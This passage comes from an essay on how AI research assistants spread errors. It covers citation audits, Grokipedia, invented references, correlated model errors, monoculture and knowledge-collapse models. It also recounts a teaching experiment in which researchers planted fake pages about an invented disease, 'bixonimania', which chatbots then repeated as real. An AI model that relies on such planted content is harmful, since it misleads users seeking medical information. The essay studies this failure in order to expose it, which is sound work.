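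| Who wrote the text | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical authors (Baethge and Jergas) | any misrepresentation of the source | 16.9% |
| Medical authors (Baethge and Jergas) | serious misrepresentation | 8.0% |
| Google AI Overviews (Xu and colleagues) | cited pages lack the claim, contradict it or disagree about it | 11.0% |
| Five deep research products (Narayanan Venkit and colleagues) | cited page does not support the statement | 21–50% |
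| Eleven commercial models (Onweller and colleagues) | cited page contradicts the facts, lacks them or leaves them uncertain | 23–61% |

On these figures, Google's short summaries do not look clearly worse than medical authors, while deep research agents probably do. But the audits defined errors differently, and the definition can greatly affect the error rate. Liu, Zhou and colleagues mention studies of human authors with error rates from 6.7 percent to over 80 percent. Many of the medical studies also counted citing a review for another paper's finding as an error, whereas the AI audits would accept that citation if the review supported the claim.

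*OpenBioRQ* (2026) is closer in subject to the medical studies. Three open-weight models made 4,649 citations to real sources when answering biomedical research questions. The cited source fully supported the claim in 37 percent of cases, partly supported it in 47 percent, and did not support it in 16 percent, or 11 percent according to a second AI judge. Both figures for unsupported claims are somewhat above the 8.0 percent for serious human errors, but the judges saw only titles and abstracts, so they could have missed support elsewhere in a paper.

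Two studies measured changes in wording the same way for people and models, which allows a fairer comparison. Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of 100 medical articles with summaries of the same articles by experts at *NEJM Journal Watch*, which briefs doctors on new research. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the AI summaries. Belem and colleagues applied their measure to news stories people had written about the same scientific findings. The stories changed the certainty of 24 percent of the findings, compared with 44 to 75 percent for the five models in their main test.

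Both results suggest that the models did worse than skilled writers. But the experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* write for other doctors and have little reason to exaggerate, and a university press office might do worse. The journalists had not received the same instructions as the models, and could have read the whole paper. I put more weight on the comparison with the medical experts, though it covers only older models, none of them Claude.

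### Faithful to a mistaken source

A sentence can match its source exactly and still be false. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026), specialists judged AI-written reviews of research they knew well, on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The researchers gave 102 articles to OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM.

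When the tools listed one supporting quotation per article, all the quotations from Codex and Claude Code were exact, and so were 94 of NotebookLM's 101. They were much worse at judging what the articles had contributed. A published review had found that 84 of the 102 articles mentioned the plume only in passing, but Claude Code classed 34 of those 84 as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 65 and Codex 66. Such mistakes can make a claim look better studied than it is, much as citations to papers without data did in Greenberg's network.

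Each tool also wrote a review. Their instructions were not to turn repeated unsupported claims into facts, and to describe something as a consensus only if the articles demonstrated one. NotebookLM still wrote of an "absolute consensus" in its review, and a specialist who did not know which tool had written which review challenged the phrase.

The 1968 paper that first described the plume defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. One of the reviews instead described it as a warm, moist layer of air. Several of the 102 articles do the same, so checking the review's description against them would not have caught the discrepancy.

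## How AI text becomes a source for later work

An AI report can become a source once someone publishes it where a search engine can find it. In the insole example, the last report in the chain said that sensor insoles cut falls among older people by 30 percent. Suppose a care home operator copies that sentence onto its website, and another assistant finds the page and cites it alongside the newspaper and the trade magazine. The claim now has one more source, but it still rests on the insole company's one trial.

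For false support to grow in this way, four things have to happen:

1. An assistant repeats the claim without naming its origin. If the report had said "in the manufacturer's own trial", later readers could have recognised the copy.
2. Someone publishes the text without checking it or saying where it came from.
3. A search index stores the page as a separate document. Rewording makes this more likely.
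4. Another assistant cites the new page in addition to the old ones. If the new page merely takes the place of an old one, the claim has no more sources than before.

How far a claim spreads this way depends on how many new pages each page leads to. Suppose assistants repeat a page's claim in 200 answers, and one answer in 500 ends up on a page that a search engine stores. Each page then leads to 0.4 new ones on average, and those lead to others, for an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 pages, including the first. At 0.8 new pages each, the total is 5, and at 1 or more it has no limit. In practice, growth should slow, since ten pages about insoles will not make ten times as many people ask about them. But a claim can mislead people without runaway growth, because two extra pages can make one source look like three.

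Researchers have seen these steps mostly in separate cases. Following one claim through all four is hard because conversations with assistants are usually private.

### A disease that does not exist

The best-documented case began when Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, wanted to show students how information gets into language models. In early 2024 she and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition they blamed on blue light from screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers posted online without peer review) about it, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*.

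The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), appeared on 6 May 2024 and described a trial in which blue light darkened the skin around people's eyes. It contained many signs that it was fake. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", the methods section calls the participants "made-up", and the funders include a foundation named after Sideshow Bob, a cartoon villain. Three of the nine references have bixonimania in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had published the term.

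Most of these warnings are missing from the abstract. An assistant that read only the abstract would have had to notice that the "blue" light had wavelengths from green to red, or that some participants had skin types Q and Z on a scale from I to VI.

Chatbots were describing bixonimania as a real disease even before the second preprint came out. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "intriguing and relatively rare", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. In the Scientific American interview *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström attributes this mainly to the contents of training data. But companies rarely train and release a model within weeks, so at least some of the systems had probably found pages about the disease through live search. Some of the questions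 named the disease. When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, then bixonimania after she had ruled out other explanations.

On 27 November 2024, the peer-reviewed journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients in India with dark circles around their eyes. Patients with more severe darkening reported more screen time. In discussing this result, the paper cited the second preprint and called bixonimania, the invented disease, "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure", which would conveniently explain the link with screen time.

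Nothing in the article shows whether an assistant supplied the reference. The authors could have found the preprint with an ordinary search for blue light and dark circles. Invented conditions can reach journals by other routes. In August 2025, Retraction Watch (2025) reported on a case report in *Medicine* about a man with his heart in his abdomen. Critics believed its images came from a satirical 2015 paper about a condition of the same name, and the journal retracted the case report a week later.

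The last step of the loop is also uncertain. Osmanovic Thunström says the *Cureus* article made language models more likely to treat bixonimania as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. That is plausible, but she gives no before-and-after results in the interview. The case shows that a few planted pages can reach both chatbots and a journal, but it does not establish that either influenced the other.

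*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, 16 months after publishing it. *Nature* published its report on 7 April. Three days later, the preprint server withdrew the second preprint, supposedly by Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep (2024), for "fabricated and non-authentic content". The preprint had been online for almost two years.

Some Wikipedia errors have been repeated by outside sources that Wikipedia then cited as evidence. In 2008 a student added a nickname he had made up, "Brazilian aardvark", to the article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon. As Eric Randall recounted in *How a Raccoon Became an Aardvark* (2014), British newspapers picked up the name, and Wikipedia later cited one of them to support it. Wikipedia keeps a dated public record of every edit, so anyone can check that the nickname appeared there first. An AI answer normally leaves no public record, which would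 make similar circular sourcing much harder to detect.

### How many cited pages AI has written

Assistants already cite a good deal of text that AI probably wrote. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English-language questions through their consumer websites. The 257 questions about health and 175 about politics came from real conversations with AI search engines in 2025, and the 280 about the environment came from users of a climate chatbot in 2023.

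The 2,848 answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers extracted the text of 19,154 of them (73 percent) and ran it through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram rated 3,056 pages, or 16 percent, as likely or highly likely to be AI-written. The researchers did not count another 283 that it rated as possibly AI-written. (The paper's section on limitations says "one in five", which does not match these results.)

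The detector, Pangram, made no mistakes on 200 human texts from before 2022 or on 200 texts from recent models. But it missed 33 (31 percent) of 105 articles from seven news and lifestyle sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-written text. Another detector, GPTZero, missed 32 of these articles, and the two gave different results on 19.

If Pangram missed 31 percent of AI-written pages everywhere and never flagged a human-written one, the true share of AI-written pages would be 16/0.69, or about 23 percent. The real miss rate may be lower, because nobody confirmed that AI had written all 105 articles. Pangram raised no false alarms on 200 texts, but its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1.5 percent, which would account for roughly one of the 16 percentage points.

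The engines differed widely:

| Engine | Pages cited per answer | Gini index of cited domains | Cited pages flagged as AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 14.7 | 0.65 | 7.3% |
| Gemini | 7.3 | 0.60 | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 7.9 | 0.56 | 9.4% |
| Copilot | 8.4 | 0.49 | 27.8% |

For all four engines together, the Gini index of citations across domains was 0.68. The 25 most-cited domains received 24 percent of citations, while 59 percent of domains received only one citation. Copilot spread its citations most evenly and cited the most AI-written pages, while ChatGPT spread its citations least evenly and cited the fewest. With only four engines, this could be a coincidence. But the pages flagged as AI-written came overwhelmingly from rarely cited sites, and the top 25 domains supplied only 3 percent of them. An assistant that cites a wider range of sites may therefore cite more AI-written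 text.

The 16 percent figure does not measure how many sources took their claims from an AI assistant. A page can be AI-written and still report new evidence. Some of the flagged pages were papers in PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical research, and the researchers may have used a model to polish their English while reporting their own data. A person can also write a page in their own words but take every claim in it from an assistant.

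The engines cited 28 flagged pages from Factually, which describes itself as an "AI-powered research tool", so some AI research assistants were in effect using another one as a source. Allaham and Diakopoulos also checked 200 flagged pages from across the sample by hand and found no statement that AI had helped write them.

### An encyclopedia written by AI

Grokipedia, which Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, produces AI-written sources on a much larger scale. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) explains that xAI's model Grok writes and revises the articles and chooses the citations, while readers can only suggest corrections. By mid-January 2026 Grokipedia had more than six million articles, according to EDMO's *Elon Musk's latest move*. The same article reports that the fact-checking site PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's entries often come almost entirely from Wikipedia. If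 an assistant cites both encyclopedias for material that Grokipedia took from Wikipedia, both citations have the same origin.

Some of Grokipedia's articles carry a notice that they reuse Wikipedia's text under its Creative Commons licence. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared the articles without this notice with Wikipedia's articles on the same subjects. Grokipedia's were 3.2 times as likely to cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, and 13 times as likely to cite one they have blacklisted. A longer article with more citations has more chances to include a bad one, so these ratios do not mean the average citation is worse by the same factor.

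Other companies' assistants have started to cite Grokipedia. Dataconomy, summarising tests by the *Guardian*, reports that ChatGPT cited it on obscure topics, including for claims about the historian Sir Richard Evans that the newspaper had already debunked. ChatGPT did not cite it on HIV/AIDS or the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, topics on which the press had widely reported Grokipedia's inaccuracies. Anthropic's Claude also cited Grokipedia for some questions. OpenAI replied that it aims to draw on "a broad range of publicly available sources and viewpoints".

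This pattern fits the Fudan team's tests with invented concepts, in which planted pages had the most influence on subjects nobody else had written about. Readers are also least likely to spot mistakes on those subjects.

### Invented references that other papers copy

Authors often copy references from other papers' lists, so an invented reference can spread from paper to paper. Invented references were spreading before chatbots existed. Anne-Wil Harzing's *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017) describes a non-existent paper, "The art of writing a scientific article", that had received almost 400 citations. A publisher had used it as a sample reference in its guide for authors. Many of the citations were in conference papers whose authors had apparently left the sample in place.

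Language models can now produce many more references to papers that do not exist, and the usual check, looking a paper up, may not catch them. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them. An invented paper that a few authors have cited can therefore have an entry and a citation count, and a careful author who looks it up may conclude that it exists.

Two papers can contain the same invented reference without one having copied it from the other. Naser's tests suggest that different models occasionally invent the same reference, so two authors using different assistants could each receive it independently. To show copying, a researcher would need further evidence, such as a shared misprint or a passage that both papers took from the same place.

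### How this differs from model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety when developers train models on the output of earlier models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the output of the one before it. Rare words and facts disappeared first, because each model's output contained slightly fewer of them than its training data. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept 10 percent of the original text in every round, the models deteriorated only slightly.

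*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) examines what happens when developers add generated data to the real data and keep all of it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data each round makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/*k* of the pool in round *k*, and its noise adds only 1/*k*² as much to the error. Because these contributions (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) add up to no more than about 1.64, the error stays below about 1.64 times its starting value however many rounds there are. Small language models showed the same pattern.

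Keeping real data in the training set may not fully prevent the harm from AI-generated data. Dohmatob and colleagues argue in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that even a small fixed share of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

The republication loop does not require any training, because the new text enters through search. Keeping old material also has opposite effects on the two problems. Real data prevent or limit model collapse even as generated text accumulates around them. But if the insole company's press release stays online while AI-written pages accumulate, the claim gains apparent support, and an assistant counts the press release as part of that support. The experiment with twelve rounds of model-written papers was closer to this loop, because the models stayed the same and only the pool of papers changed.

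### Do corrections travel as well as errors?

Corrections of prominent falsehoods seem to reach chatbots fairly well. Huo and colleagues at NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, on 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. They reported in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. A year earlier, NewsGuard reported in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* that chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time, and named AI-written content farms among the causes. The two tests used different questions, so they do not measure how much chatbots have improved.

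NewsGuard had fact checks for the stories in the NPR test, so there were corrections for the chatbots to find. But a correction does not always stop a model from repeating a false claim. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about false claims before and after it published articles correcting them. Some models changed their answers, others kept giving misinformation, and one added a new error.

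Bixonimania, a fake disease, shows how uneven correction can be. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that ChatGPT said in March 2026 that the disease was probably made up, then said a few days later that it was real. Several systems gave better answers after the *Nature* report. This correction received far more attention than the original claim ever had because a fake disease with Sideshow Bob among its funders makes a good news story. The correction of a wrong percentage in a trade magazine would not attract that kind of attention.

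The wording of a correction also affects whether anyone finds it. The *Cureus* notice, *Retraction* (2026), says that the article contained three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", but doesn't name the disease. A search that ranks pages by rare words will therefore match "bixonimania" to the retracted article but not to the notice. The preprint's withdrawal notice has the name in its title, so it should be much easier to find.

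Hsiao and Schneider (2021), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, found that only about 5 percent of later citations of retracted biomedical papers acknowledged the retraction. An assistant could easily do better than human authors by checking every paper it cited against a database of retractions. But this check would miss a claim from a retracted paper if the assistant cited a blog that repeated the claim without naming the paper.

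An error can spread through copies that nobody tracks, and a correction has to reach each copy separately. Suppose the insole company reanalyses its trial and changes the figure on its website from 30 percent to 10. The newspaper, the blog and the care homes' page still show 30. An assistant that counts pages would find several that agree on 30 percent and one outlier, although the outlier is the only page with the trial's corrected result.

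## What happens when many people consult the same systems

A wrong answer from an AI assistant can mislead everyone who asks the question, including colleagues who might otherwise have spotted the mistake. Groups correct their members' errors when those errors are at least partly independent, but people who rely on the same assistant tend to make the same errors. A group can therefore become less accurate even as each member becomes more accurate.

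### A vote among 101 people

Suppose 101 people vote on whether a claim is true. Each is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. On average about 61 vote correctly, with a standard deviation of about five, so the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

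Now suppose that all 101 people adopt the answer of one assistant, which is right 90 percent of the time. Each person's accuracy rises from 60 to 90 percent, but the group's accuracy falls from 98 to 90 percent.

Whether sharing the assistant is a mistake depends on how well the group would have done without it:

| Voters without the assistant | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| 101 independent people, each right 60% of the time | 98% |
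| 11 independent people, each right 60% of the time | 75% |
| 101 people, each right 60% of the time overall, who share a misconception on a fifth of the questions | 80% |
| 101 independent people, each right 45% of the time | 16% |

A shared assistant would be as accurate as each group if its accuracy equaled the figure on the right. An assistant that is right 99 percent of the time would improve all four groups, and one that is right 90 percent of the time would improve all but the first. In the third row, each person is right 65 percent of the time on most questions but only 40 percent of the time on the rest, where the majority is nearly always wrong. Real groups probably resemble that row more than the first, since people read the same newspapers and went to similar schools, so it would be unfair to compare an assistant with a group of perfectly independent thinkers.

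The group's accuracy also depends on how many people follow the assistant. If only 5 of the 101 voters follow it and the rest stay independent, the group is right almost 99 percent of the time, slightly more often than before, because it has gained a few well-informed votes. With 20 followers, accuracy falls to 93 percent. With 40, it falls to 90 percent, the same as if everyone followed, because the other 61 voters can hardly ever outvote the followers when the assistant is wrong.

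The same trade-off applies to numerical estimates. For any group,

(error of the average)² = average of (individual error)² − variance of the estimates.

Suppose the insoles really cut falls by 10 percent. Three people guess 0, 10 and 26 percent. Their average is 12, which is off by only 2 points, although their squared errors average 119. After consulting one assistant, they guess 16, 18 and 20. Their squared errors now average 67, so they are more accurate as individuals, but their average is off by 8 points. *Metawisdom of the Crowd* (2023) shows that, in general, a shared aid improves the group's accuracy only if it reduces individual error faster than it reduces diversity.

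### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Using different AI products protects people less than it would if the models erred independently. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

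Random choice is a weak baseline for this agreement, because a well-written wrong option can mislead people as well as models. Some of the agreement may also come from mistakes in the answer key, which would make the best models appear to share errors. Still, when two models do share an error, comparing their answers will not reveal it, whatever the cause.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports even closer agreement on a legal test, where models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent, partly because the vote counted weak and strong models equally. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but 15 random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer about 99 percent of the time.

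Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77. By the formula for partly dependent sources, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that figure above 1.3. However, this measure exaggerates how much the models have in common, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who answered "50 percent" to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

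Some combinations of models do help. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) also found that many leading models make highly correlated forecasts, but its strongest combinations mixed accurate models that differed from one another. Grok 4 contributed more than its share because its forecasts were less like the others'.

The models in Kim and colleagues' study and in Spiro's answered without searching the web. Search could make errors more independent, since different AI search products mostly cite different pages. But different pages can carry the same press release, and in Alemohammad and colleagues' experiment, models from three companies, given the same list of papers, largely favored the same ones.

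Agreement between several assistants is therefore hard to interpret. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) calculates how often independent advisers should disagree. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, yet at least two advisers dissent in 61 percent of cases. Unanimity on a single question doesn't show whether the assistants are all right or all wrong, but someone who consults 20 assistants on many hard questions and hardly ever sees two dissent should suspect that they share their errors.

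### Monoculture and the second choice

In a monoculture, many people or institutions rely on the same system, or on systems that make similar errors. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a monoculture can do harm even without the kind of rare disaster people usually fear, such as a disease that destroys a field planted with a single variety of crop. In their model, two firms each hire one candidate, in random order. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses an algorithm that is more accurate and gives both firms the same ranking. Under two conditions on the errors in the rankings, there is always some algorithm that it is in both firms' interest to adopt, although both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

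A simplified case with invented numbers shows how this can happen. One candidate is far better than the rest. Each firm recognises this person 60 percent of the time and the algorithm does so 80 percent of the time, with independent errors. Anyone who fails to recognise the best candidate ranks them last. A firm's chance of hiring the best candidate is then:

| | Rival judges for itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
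|---|---|---|
| Firm judges for itself | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each has a 40 percent chance of hiring the best candidate, compared with 42 percent when neither does. If the algorithm misses the best candidate, the second firm repeats the first firm's mistake, whereas an independent evaluation would often have corrected it. If the algorithm were right 90 percent of the time, both firms would do better sharing it than if neither used it.

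Kim and colleagues simulated a similar market with real résumés. Each of 20 firms hiring for the same job used a randomly chosen language model to rank the applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants received no interview from any firm, whereas almost everyone would have received one if the firms had chosen applicants at random. Some of those excluded were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the exclusions were harmful. If all 20 firms had used the same model, 75 percent of applicants would have received no interview. Using different models therefore gave applicants a much better chance than using a single model would have, even though the models' errors were correlated.

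The size of the loss is disputed. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss for one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare. It is still not known how large the loss could be in other models of monoculture.

The hiring analogy fits research assistants better when their users are competing. Two laboratories that ask an assistant which project is most promising are in much the same position as the two firms, because the second team to finish gains little. Two readers who ask whether insoles prevent falls are not competing, but they lose the benefit of a second, independent look at the question.

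### Do users pass the errors on?

Even if an assistant is prone to the same mistake with everyone, its users may not all repeat it, because they word their questions differently, receive different answers, or check what they are told.

Whether varied answers help depends on whether the assistant is sometimes wrong on every question or always wrong on some. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of being right on every question. If its answers to different users varied independently, a majority of 101 users would almost never be wrong. But it could also be right every time on nine-tenths of questions and wrong every time on the rest, perhaps because the only pages about them repeat a false claim. In that case, rewording the question doesn't correct the answer, and the majority is right 90 percent of the time.

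Personalised answers don't guarantee independence either. An assistant can describe the same faulty trial to the care home manager and the physiotherapist in quite different words. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) reports a simulation of group discussions in which tailoring answers to each user increased a model's influence on opinions when the model tended to agree or disagree with its users.

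Checking is more promising, but its effect on a group has a threshold. Suppose the assistant gives all 101 people the same wrong answer, and each independently notices the error 40 percent of the time. The majority will be wrong in about 98 percent of cases. If each notices it 60 percent of the time, the majority will be right in about 98 percent. Making users modestly more sceptical could therefore help a lot, provided that they don't tend to miss the same errors.

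A randomised experiment at a Chinese hospital came out on the right side of this threshold. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, had 336 medical trainees judge whether 30 lung scans showed cancer. Some trainees saw the advice of a diagnostic AI that was right on 25 of the scans. The researchers then combined the trainees' answers into simulated committees of three that decided by majority:

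| AI advice | Average trainee | Committee of three | Committee if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 70.5% | 75.6% |
| During training only | 71.0% | 73.3% | 79.7% |
| During diagnosis only | 75.5% | 82.6% | 84.9% |
| During both | 81.3% | 88.8% | 90.8% |

The trainees who saw advice while diagnosing all received it from the same system, yet their committees came closer to the accuracy that independent errors would have given. Committees with advice in both phases also outperformed the AI, which scored 83.3 percent. The main reason is that these trainees rejected the AI's wrong verdicts about two-thirds of the time and its correct ones only 16 percent of the time. Giving trainees advice only during training made their errors slightly more similar once the AI was gone.

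This is good evidence that a shared system does not have to harm a group. But the finding about wrong advice rests on only five scans, the ones the AI got wrong. The trainees could also see the scan, with the suspicious spot outlined. Someone who reads an AI report about insoles sees the report and perhaps a few links, and would have to find the trial to see comparable evidence.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) cites research in which people could not distinguish correct from incorrect AI advice. Across ten datasets, it found better results when a person and the AI answered separately and a second person, who had seen neither answer, settled any disagreement. Unlike asking people to review the AI's answer, this procedure keeps the human judgements independent of the AI.

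Another randomised experiment contains a hint of the feared pattern. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), 991 people forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in a month. Each had a weak chatbot that would not forecast, a GPT-4 Turbo assistant told to follow good forecasting practice, or the same model told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events happen. Both GPT-4 Turbo assistants improved individual forecasts. Their effect on the crowd depended on a single question about Bitcoin. With that question left out, the errors were as follows, on a scale that makes the questions comparable:

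| Assistant | Average individual error | Error based on the group's median |
|---|---|---|
| Weak chatbot | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, good practice | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, biased on purpose | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Without the Bitcoin question, people with the biased assistant were more accurate on average than those with the weak chatbot, but less accurate as a group. With the question included, the biased assistant's group did best of the three. The researchers had not planned the analysis that excludes the question, and they conclude that the results give no clear picture. It is also not entirely clear from the paper whether the last column is the error of the median forecast or the median of people's errors, and only the former measures the wisdom of a crowd.

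Spiro looked for an effect outside the laboratory, on the forecasting site Metaculus. For 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, he compared the crowd's forecast shortly before the launch with its forecast about three months later. The crowd's forecasts moved slightly towards those of language models. But the models often correctly predicted what later happened, and once he allowed for this, he found no significant influence. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one he estimated. The model forecasts also came from systems that did not exist in early 2023, and few forecasters can have relied on a chatbot at that time. The forecasters were also much more accurate than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

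None of these experiments tested whether a false belief spreads through a group because its members share an AI research assistant, as the argument predicts. The hospital study used a diagnostic system, the forecasting experiment used a chatbot without web access, and Spiro's comparison had no record of who had consulted a model. A direct test would give some groups one assistant and other groups several, include questions that the assistants get wrong, and record each group's conclusions as well as its members' answers.

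Evidence from human forecasters still makes the premise about shared errors plausible. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) analysed 1,894 people in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. Teammates, who could see one another's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as people on different teams. Forecasters who had only received the same training shared no extra errors. Team membership may not have been random, so this is a correlation. It suggests that sharing information aligns people's mistakes more than sharing a method does, and people who use the same research assistant share a source of information.

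### When researchers hear too much from one another

Early agreement among researchers can stop them from collecting the evidence that would prove them wrong. The philosopher Kevin Zollman explored this with a computer model in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010). In the model, researchers choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that is slightly better, though none of them knows it is better. Those who currently favour the new treatment try it on patients. The others use the old one, which produces no evidence about the new one. Everyone then updates their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with.

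If all researchers see each other's results, one unlucky run can lead the whole field to drop a new treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Some researchers will still be trying the treatment when better results come in if each hears from only a few others. The less connected group takes longer to agree but is more often right. The disagreement is useful only if it is temporary, because a field that never agreed would not benefit from its evidence.

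The effect is easy to calculate in a one-round version. The old treatment works for 50 percent of patients and the new one for 51. Ten researchers each try the new one on ten patients, and give up on it if fewer than half of the patients they know about recover. If they pool their results, the chance that all ten give up is 38 percent. If each sees only their own patients, each has a 35 percent chance of giving up, but the chance that all ten do is about 1 in 34,000.

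Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor replied in 2017 that less communication helps only in a limited range of cases, mainly when the problem is hard because the treatments are very similar, the studies small and the researchers few. The one-round version shows the same pattern. If the new treatment works for 60 percent of patients, a group that pools its results has a less than 2 percent chance of giving up, down from 38 percent. If it works for 51 percent but each researcher treats a thousand patients, the chance is about 2 percent. In such cases, sharing everything is faster than sharing less and nearly as safe.

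An assistant that gives every researcher the same summary of the literature resembles the fully connected group. It may be worse in one respect, because Zollman's researchers share data while an assistant often passes on a conclusion. But it could also bring a neglected result to people who would never have heard of it, as a good search would have done for the six critical papers on the muscle disease. These simulations are more useful for identifying which conditions to look for than for estimating how often those conditions occur in science.

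### Knowledge collapse

Andrew Peterson introduced the term knowledge collapse for a slower kind of loss. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition, a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. In Peterson's model, people can learn in the traditional way, which draws on the full range of what is known, or through AI, which costs less but mostly returns the common part of that range. When AI is cheap enough, most people use it. Rare knowledge then drops out of circulation, and people come to believe that the world is less varied than it is. Collapse is not inevitable, because people, unlike a language model trained on its own output, can notice that rare knowledge is valuable and look for it, as long as they still know there is some to find.

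*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents an economic model that attributes the problem to people's incentives to learn. The model assumes that good decisions require both general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. An investor, for example, needs to know both how shares and bonds differ and how much risk they can personally tolerate (Stone Center, *AI and Collective Knowledge*, 2026).

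The model works in four steps:

1. When people make an effort to learn, they find out about their own situation and also add a little to the general stock. A care home that tests insoles on its own residents may publish the result.
2. An AI agent then gives people accurate advice about their own situation, so they make less effort.
3. Less effort means fewer additions to the general stock, although nobody intended to withhold anything.
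4. As the stock shrinks, learning pays less, because the two kinds of knowledge are useful only in combination. Effort falls again.

The feedback in the fourth step can turn a decline into a collapse. If a tenth of general knowledge went out of date each year and people halved their contributions but made no further cuts, the stock would settle at half its old level. With the feedback, it can keep falling. According to the abstract of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, for general knowledge to vanish eventually, effort must respond strongly enough to the quality of AI advice, and that advice must be accurate enough. In the model, better advice can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, but better ways of pooling what people learn always help.

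The Stone Center draws a drastic policy conclusion from this: a temporary moratorium on agentic AI, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that this policy is politically infeasible and that people have raised similar alarms about earlier technologies. Its stronger objections are to the model's assumptions. The model assumes that AI cannot produce general knowledge, but an AI that ran its own trials of insoles and published them would add to the stock of knowledge that the model predicts will shrink. The result also depends on how strongly people's effort responds to AI advice, which nobody has measured.

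The same critique cites a 25 percent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions. That fits the third step, but the site has lost little knowledge if the missing posts are mostly repeat questions that chatbots now answer.

A second model, from *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), applies more directly to everyone using the same system. It compares one global AI that combines everyone's beliefs with several local ones trained on nearby people or particular topics. Local systems improve learning in every environment the paper considers, while replacing them with a global one makes learning worse on at least one dimension. Like the first model's findings, these are mathematical results, not observations.

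### Is the range of knowledge narrowing?

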